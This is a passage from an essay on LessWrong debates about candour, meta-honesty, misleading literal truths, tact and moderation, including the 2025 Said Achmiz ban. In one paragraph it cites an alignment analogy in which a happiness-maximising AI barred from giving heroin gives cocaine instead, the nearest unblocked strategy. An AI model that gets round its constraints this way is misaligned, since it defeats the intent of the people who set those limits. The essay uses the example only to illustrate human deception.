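When a subject is banned, some people discuss the general principles behind it instead. Wei Dai's *Against Premature Abstraction of Political Issues* argues that this makes disagreements harder to resolve, because finding the right principle takes work and people who can't see the original dispute can't help. In the 2009 debate, three other veteran members had tried to explain what made a comment offensive before Wei Dai made his own attempt, and they could all see the comments.

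He also thought people with a strong opinion on the hidden issue would tend to choose principles that supported it. They might sincerely believe the principle was their reason, and readers who didn't know about the issue would have no way to check. The discussion would then get stuck, because one side would keep defending a weak argument for the sake of a conclusion that it felt sure of but nobody had mentioned, and this could happen even if the conclusion was correct.

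Vanessa Kosoy, another LessWrong user, had already made a similar complaint about Davis himself. His posts about the philosophy of language drew on his dispute over gender categories, and she said that he kept bringing in his hobbyhorse in an abstract form, so she couldn't argue about the real question. She objected to having to listen to hints that she wasn't allowed to answer, though she didn't want to censor his opinion on that question.

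Davis thought readers should judge an argument about statistics or language on its merits, whatever else its author might use it for. He compared himself to someone who writes about Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and offends Christians because atheists use it too. But in a footnote to the calculator discussion, he accepted that keeping to abstractions had the drawback Wei Dai and Kosoy described. He mentioned this drawback again when he declined to apply *Speaking Truth to Power Is a Schelling Point* to LessWrong.

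A ban can also favour one side. Another LessWrong user had learned a rule meant to prevent this: if people get punished for saying X, nobody should argue against X either, because X's supporters can't reply. The rule works when both opinions look political. But as a commenter in the dispute with Kosoy observed, challenging the official view usually looks more political than defending it, so a norm against politics tends to protect whatever people already believe.

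### When the truth costs more than a grant

Kolmogorov risked prison or death, and a commenter complained that Davis's story leaves such penalties out. Davis admitted that the example favoured candour. He thought he could remove the bias by posing everything as abstract mathematics, but that fewer people would understand it and he might just hide his agenda in the assumptions. He said he could look for examples that went against his own side in future, and told readers to give him no credit for this until he did.

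Davis went further in January 2020, in reply to a comment on his post about "The Lie", a poem attributed to Walter Raleigh that tells the powerful unwelcome truths about themselves. The commenter asked whether his views would change if the truth were two, ten or a hundred times as offensive as he thought. Davis answered that they would at some multiple, though he didn't know which. He said he would deny what the poem says about potentates if they were going to murder him on the spot for not denying it.

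This is a substantial concession, because he says he would tell an outright lie, which his model forbids even at x = 0. His defence was that "speak the truth, even if your voice trembles" is a slogan, not a procedure to carry out literally. He thought a culture with that slogan might be able to do science, but he predicted that a culture whose slogan told people to calculate whether to speak the truth would fail at it, because people could too easily produce a calculation that excused them.

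The questioner said this sounded like telling people they should always speak the truth because saying so has good consequences, even though they shouldn't always speak it. The questioner also feared that the slogan would go wrong in practice, because people who wanted to feel brave might announce that the Emperor was missing one shoe, whether he was naked or fully dressed. Another commenter doubted Davis's prediction and thought people could train their judgement about consequences by studying history or thought experiments.

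"Unconditional" honesty, then, seems to mean honesty that no ordinary cost can override. On Davis's scale this is a very high x, not an infinite one, so he needs a reason why it won't slide lower. A threat of murder provides one, because it is rare and easy to recognise. But "speak the truth unless someone will kill you for it" is a salient intermediate point, and his model assumes there are none. It is close to full candour, and a coalition could probably keep to it. The rule gives no guidance about losing a job or most of one's friends, which are much more common penalties.

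Davis suspected that people exaggerate those penalties. In the calculator discussion, he suggested that someone whose enemies were only bluffing about burning down the factory should tell them to do their worst. He had sometimes defended this attitude with decision theory, but he admitted that it came from temperament and that he probably wouldn't change his behaviour if the mathematics didn't support it. He also asked his questioner under the Raleigh post whether they had tested how dangerous speech was. The questioner replied that they were mostly worried about harm to public discussion, not to themselves.

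### Can speakers predict what their caution will achieve?

That worry gives people a reason to hold back even when they are personally safe. In another LessWrong exchange, someone said they believed the prospect of advanced AI made stopping global warming less valuable, but were willing never to say so. They expected many listeners to respond by taking advanced AI less seriously, and they cared more about people being right about AI.

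In 2026, an essayist on LessWrong argued that people are usually wrong to trust predictions of this kind. The essay discussed attempts to shift the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme. To shift it reliably, a speaker would have to know how allies, opponents and journalists will react to the speaker and to one another. Successes are easy to explain afterwards, and people rarely write about careful phrasing that achieved nothing.

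One of the essayist's examples was "Defund the Police", which activists adopted in 2020, partly in the hope that an extreme demand would make moderate reforms look reasonable. Republicans attached the slogan to Democrats who had never supported it, and the moderate reforms became less popular by association. Another example was the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. For years, many of its members thought that AI could cause human extinction but spoke about it in milder terms. When AI improved and the public became interested almost overnight, the movement's public position was weaker than its members' beliefs. The essayist conceded that building credibility in those years had probably helped, and that this account of the episode was open to the same criticism as other explanations made in hindsight.

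A commenter objected that it is hard to say which speech is strategic. Sincere supporters of defunding the police could reply that a milder slogan would have misrepresented their views, so accusing them of strategy would just repeat the original disagreement about policing. The essayist agreed that there was no clear line and claimed only that elaborate strategies tend to fail. Another reader had once been advised to stay away from an event with British policymakers because the reader's views sounded too crazy, and the essayist thought this might well have been good advice.

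The argument from unpredictability is convincing about mass opinion, but it implies that the benefits of candour are hard to predict too. It is weaker against Davis's coalition, which wants money from a few officials and can learn from each rejected application. The essayist accepted that strategic communication sometimes works in cases like this, when the audience is well defined and feedback is quick. The argument also doesn't rule out Aaronson's option, which depends on waiting for political changes that no dissenter controls.

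The essayist advised people who won't discuss a subject to say so openly, as the calculator does when it displays an error message. LessWrong could do that by posting a rule against political topics, but Davis's coalition couldn't do it without alerting the Emperor's men.

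## What counts as telling the whole truth, and is there room for tact?

Davis treats x = ∞ as a policy that a coalition could adopt. One commenter on *Speaking Truth to Power Is a Schelling Point* didn't think anyone could follow it, because nobody has time to write down every inconvenient thought. The commenter didn't even have time to publish the convenient thoughts that seemed likely to improve the world. Even someone who wants to be completely candid has to choose what to say, and the commenter wanted an honest process for choosing. A good process might give people a new Schelling fence.

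### Choosing which truths to tell

Another commenter pointed out that a coalition faces the same problem when it decides what to investigate. Documenting beetles leaves less time for bees, and the coalition has to guess which will be more useful before it has the data. Davis presents this reliance on current beliefs as the start of a slippery slope, but the commenter thought a group couldn't operate without it.

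Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best while paying for every pull. The commenter suggested partial remedies, such as distrusting extreme estimates and dividing control of the research budget among several rival models of the world. If a fifth of the coalition's budget were assigned to a model in which the Emperor's wardrobe mattered, somebody would keep studying the wardrobe even if most members found it dull.

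Without a safeguard like this, a coalition could have an infinite x and still never learn about the clothes. Davis's rule covers only truths that members have already noticed, so a group that only studies beetles far from the palace can follow it by reporting everything it sees. A third commenter described a related trick, in which an organisation defines its mission to exclude awkward truths. A member who raises them then speaks only as a private individual, without the group's protection.

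Davis could reply that full candour is a rule about members' reasons for speaking or staying silent. They would choose what to say by its importance, without considering its effect on the grant. Limited time would then be no objection, since a member who leaves out a trivial fact isn't doing it for the money. But colleagues would struggle to tell whether someone had left out the truth about the Emperor's clothes because of a deadline or to avoid displeasing the Emperor, and the person might not know either.

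### The wizard's oath

A ban on false statements mostly avoids the problem of selection, because people can comply by keeping quiet. Yudkowsky discusses such a ban in *Meta-Honesty* (2018), taking it from Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, where wizards may withhold the truth but never say anything false. Davis's coalition keeps this wizard's oath even at x = 0. Yudkowsky thinks the oath makes people easier to believe, and that asking whether each sentence is literally true helps them notice their own half-truths.

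Yudkowsky had never urged anyone else to adopt the oath. Someone who is miserable and hears "How are you?" has to think quickly to find an answer that is both true and socially acceptable. He would also lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic, so he couldn't honestly promise to keep the oath.

Refusing to answer only works in special cases. A navy can always decline to say which submarines carry nuclear weapons. But someone who hid a fugitive last night gives the secret away by saying "I can't confirm or deny what I was doing", unless they also say it after every quiet evening at home.

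Yudkowsky's alternative code is "Don't lie when a normal highly honest person wouldn't", and also to be absolutely honest when somebody asks which hypothetical situations would make you lie under the code. Suppose a friend knows that Yudkowsky would lie to protect a fugitive cannabis seller but not to hide a trip to the cinema. If he says he stayed at home, the friend can rule out that he went to the cinema, but not that he was protecting a fugitive. Questioners must not use the code to extract facts about what happened, and people who feel pressured can decline to answer.

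The code therefore allows some lies, but never a lie about when one would lie. Yudkowsky was unsure that people could follow it. He thought they tend to ignore any rule that admits exceptions, which is why they call "don't kill" absolute while exempting soldiers. He feared they would hear meta-honesty as permission to lie as long as they admitted when they would. This resembles Davis's worry about thresholds. Yudkowsky's answer was to apply the absolute rule to what people say about when they would lie, where they could keep it.

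### The nearest permitted deception

Davis replied in December 2019 with *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases*. He couldn't remember the last time he had told an unambiguous lie, because he so rarely needed to. Calling a sentence "literally true" can mean that it is true as the audience will understand it, or only that it is true under at least one interpretation. The first test is hard to apply, and the second rules out very little.

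Davis borrowed an idea from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. If designers forbid a happiness-maximising AI to give people heroin, it will give them cocaine instead, the nearest strategy the designers haven't blocked. He argued that people who have strong reasons to deceive but aren't allowed to lie will likewise turn to the nearest kind of deception that is allowed. They may become very good at it while taking pride in their honesty.

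Davis's example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. The State Science Institute fears for its funding because a private company has invented a better alloy than the institute's own metallurgists have. The institute issues a statement warning that after heavy use "a sudden fissure may appear", and that it cannot entirely rule out an unknown molecular reaction. Davis imagines a young scientist drafting this statement for a boss who expects a bad report, although the alloy has beaten steel in every test. The scientist checks each sentence and finds it literally true.

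A reader who knew about the corruption might conclude that the alloy was excellent if this was the worst the Institute could find. But most readers would trust the Institute because it claims to speak for science. They can't demand a correction, since the statement contains nothing to refute.

One commenter, who prescribes medication, tells patients who ask for the newest drug that it has passed some small trials but that dangerous problems often turn up in the first years of use. The commenter noticed that this advice, though sensible, sounds much like the Institute's statement. A public that tried to punish every misleading hint would probably punish the doctor too, so the commenter thought everyday morality had to stick to clear cases such as lying, even though misleading people is also bad.

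A reviewer defended meta-honesty by suggesting that someone could ask the scientist whether he would write misleading statements to please his employer. The listener would know from an honest answer how to read the report. That could work in a private conversation, but newspaper readers can't question the scientist, and the code lets him decline to answer if he fears for his job.

Davis admitted that he had no "superior alternative ethical theory of honesty to offer", which is a problem for the essay about Schelling points. Schelling's couple can meet at the lost-and-found because they both know where it is. "Tell the whole truth" is just as easy to name, but one member of a group may take it to mean volunteering every doubt about a project, while another takes it to mean answering questions fully. Both could choose candour and still accuse each other of evasion. The ban on outright lies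 is clearer, although it protects the shared map much less. A group may therefore find it easy to rally around full candour but hard to judge whether someone has kept to it.

### Deep honesty

Three anonymous authors on the Effective Altruism Forum later proposed a standard of this kind. In their terms, "shallow honesty" means not saying things you know to be false, and "deep honesty" means explaining what you believe without trying to manage the listener's reaction. In one example that would fit Davis's story, a shallowly honest grant application is very optimistic and leaves out the applicant's private concerns, while a deeply honest one describes the project's weaknesses.

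They give a practical reason as well as a moral one. Listeners know things the speaker doesn't, so a manager who hears about a problem may have a solution the employee couldn't have predicted. People who read many applications learn to recognise a sales pitch, but have no reason to tell the applicant that it put them off.

Under deep honesty, a speaker chooses what to say by considering what the listener would want to know. This doesn't require telling a shop cashier everything you would tell a therapist. Its authors think attempting deep honesty all the time would be a mistake and probably impossible, and they would withhold information from people who want to use it to cause harm. When a speaker wants to be open with one audience but not with another that is also listening, they say the speaker has to weigh trust against danger. Davis's coalition is in this position, since some colleagues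 need to hear about the clothes and inspectors might overhear. Deep honesty gives the coalition's members a better idea of what candour involves, but they still have to settle the trade-off that x represents.

The authors also admitted that withholding their names fell short of deep honesty, but they worried that signing the essay would look like an attempt to win readers' trust.

### Should bad consequences keep people quiet?

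Jessica Taylor, another LessWrong writer, wrote a dialogue about this kind of trade-off. A charity claims to have saved 2,170 puppies from drowning for $1.2 million, or $553 each. Carter has spoken to former employees and believes the real number is 138, which would mean about $8,700 each. Quinn says announcing this is bad whether or not it's true, because donations will fall and more puppies will drown.

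Carter objects that Quinn's argument is circular. Losing donations is a disaster only if the charity does good work, and Carter's figure is evidence that it doesn't. Quinn assumes the charity does good work in order to argue against sharing that evidence. This is a more precise version of Davis's point about coalitions that judge their evasions using beliefs the evasions have already distorted. Carter adds that if everyone lied for good causes, Quinn would have no reason to trust the beliefs behind the argument for silence.

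Taylor's conclusion leaves some room for considering consequences. By the end, Carter accepts that individuals may keep things to themselves, and that a group may consider consequences when it chooses general rules, such as one protecting privacy. Carter only wants people to stop using a claim's bad effects as an argument against it when they are discussing whether it's true.

A commenter thought Taylor had made this too easy by choosing a case in which speaking up was clearly good. The commenter imagined a small study of a new vaccine that finds more autism among the infants who received it. Because the belief that vaccines cause autism is very probably false and harmful, the commenter argued, the researcher should tell regulators and other scientists and try to repeat the study, but not go straight to the newspapers. Taylor replied that the researcher should first become less certain that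 the belief is false, since others might be hiding similar results. The researcher could then weigh the consequences and might still decide to tell only other scientists. Taylor thus comes close to accepting the commenter's advice, since the researcher can keep accurate beliefs and still choose whom to tell.

### Does politeness hide information?

In *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue* (2023), Davis argued that politeness is largely about concealing things people would rather not hear. He thought that perfectly honest reasoners would have no use for it and that people who try to imitate them would sometimes be rude. He conceded that this is "probably not great for normal humans trying to live normal human lives".

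His real-life example is the physicist Richard Feynman. When Feynman was a junior researcher on the atomic bomb project, Niels Bohr asked to see him because everyone else was too much in awe of Bohr to disagree. Feynman spent two hours telling Bohr which of his ideas wouldn't work.

One reviewer noticed that Feynman's bluntness improved Bohr's beliefs but did not obviously improve Feynman's own. Another argued that irritated listeners reason worse, so a blunt speaker may learn something while making everyone else more stubborn. Bohr had also asked for criticism, unlike most people who receive it.

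A commenter on the post, who claimed to be blunt and well liked, saw no necessary trade-off between grace and truth. *Lack of Social Grace Is a Lack of Skill* (2025) makes a similar case with an example in which the writer asked someone why they cared about "something boring like horses" and learned no more than a polite question would have revealed. This is convincing about gratuitous rudeness, but Davis's harder cases are those where the information itself is offensive. Benjamin Hoffman, another participant in these arguments, complained that when he criticised how someone had formed an opinion, people often suggested a gentler wording that left out the criticism.

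### Safety and consent

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, agreed that the site should be devoted to seeking truth, but he thought this didn't settle how to do it. He compared the site to a hospital that treats saving lives as sacred. Such a hospital may still refuse to spend unlimited money on one child's heart transplant, because the money could buy equipment that saves more people or keep its staff from becoming exhausted.

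Arnold believed that people process language partly as a search for truth and partly as politics, and that they reason worse when a conversation starts to feel political. By 2019, billions of dollars in charitable funding were at stake in some of the community's arguments, so listeners would hear public criticism of an organisation as an attack whatever the critic intended. He suggested starting such conversations in private and publishing most of them later. He conceded that private channels help powerful people collude. He also admitted that his real reason might be selfish, because tense arguments ruined his sleep.

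His opponent in that exchange thought the money made open criticism more important, because large sums give people more reason to mislead. The opponent still accepted some norms of privacy and politeness and agreed that critics should consider when and how to speak.

Davis answered the hospital analogy with one about chemotherapy. Doctors sometimes poison patients to cure them, but a patient should check that the person with the poison isn't trying to kill them. He accepted that saying something true could occasionally leave people knowing less, but expected that most people who made this argument would be rationalising cowardice or protecting their egos. He also doubted that people needed to create a safe atmosphere before they could be honest, since anyone can "just unilaterally tell the truth". This seems to conflict with his claim that a group has to coordinate on candour, but the two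 can both be right. One person can say that the Emperor is naked, but this becomes part of the group's shared understanding only if others are willing to use it.

Another participant argued that LessWrong couldn't assume its readers had agreed to bluntness. The site had never adopted bluntness as a rule, and anyone can read it, including people its members criticise. Even among readers who did agree, defensiveness would still interfere with clear thinking, and bullies would use "I'm only telling the truth" as an excuse. This participant wanted to regulate how people said things, but not what they could say.

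The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued the other side, agreed that truth doesn't excuse bullying. He accepted that he should consider keeping quiet if a true statement would do much more harm than good and he couldn't find a better way to put it. But he thought people should presume that true and relevant statements do good. He argued that if critics first had to prevent every bad side effect, including deserved damage to someone's reputation, much useful criticism would never appear.

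### The 2025 moderation dispute

The argument about tact led to a ban on 22 August 2025, when LessWrong's head administrator, Oliver Habryka, announced that the longtime commenter Said Achmiz would be barred for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), Habryka wrote that for about seven years he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to teach Achmiz to be a good commenter by Habryka's standards. Achmiz objected that this wording assumed he had failed to learn something, when in his view he simply disagreed with the moderators about what the site's norms should be. A moderator partly agreed, describing the conflict as a clash between two cultures.

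*Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, posted in May 2026, argued that the ban contradicted LessWrong's stated values. Its author valued Achmiz as the reader most likely to expose a lack of rigour. Vaniver, a LessWrong user whose arguments it criticised, replied that the moderators still held the founding values but ranked them a little differently. In Vaniver's view, following the right principles does not excuse a discussion's failure to reach correct answers.

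Wei Dai suggested why moderators might find it hard to penalise only the manner of criticism. He thought people take offence at threats to their status, and serious criticism implies that its target deserves less status for having made a serious mistake. Habryka saw some truth in this but thought status had several dimensions. In his view, a critic can lower someone's reputation for competence without suggesting that they deserve to suffer, and he expected more reasonable criticism where people kept that basic respect.

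Davis attacked this reply in *"Some Basic Level of Mutual Respect About Whether Other People Deserve to Live"?!*. He wrote that nobody had suggested anyone deserved to die, and that critics just meant an opinion was false and the process behind it untrustworthy. Habryka answered that critics' tone and wording also suggest whether the community should punish or exile the target, and that Davis had often called for social punishment himself. Davis apologised for misreading Habryka's original point. He acknowledged that he often deliberately ignores the social implications of what he says, but still thought this was often good.

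Habryka has the better argument here, even if candour is the only standard. If readers will predictably take a criticism to mean that someone should lose their place in the community, a critic who disclaims that message is leaving out part of the truth. Davis had seen a version of this problem in 2019. He wrote that the scientist who drafted the Rearden Metal report was not a "bad person", then later explained in the comments that this was mostly a political concession to keep readers from getting defensive. He noted the irony of distorting his message to get readers to consider an essay against distortion, and hoped that explaining the concession would reduce the harm.

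The strongest argument for tolerating harsh critics is that praise means little if readers can't also criticize. A LessWrong post from October 2025 makes this point in its title, "'Yes, and—' Requires the Possibility of 'No, Because—'". Suppose half of all posts are sound, and readers praise 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the others. A praised post then has a 75% chance of being sound. If a norm of encouragement leads readers to praise 80% of the unsound posts, the chance falls to about 53%, and authors learn almost nothing from praise. But authors also lose information if a harsh critic drives away other readers who would have found mistakes. So whether banning Achmiz helped or hurt depends partly on how many such readers he was driving away.
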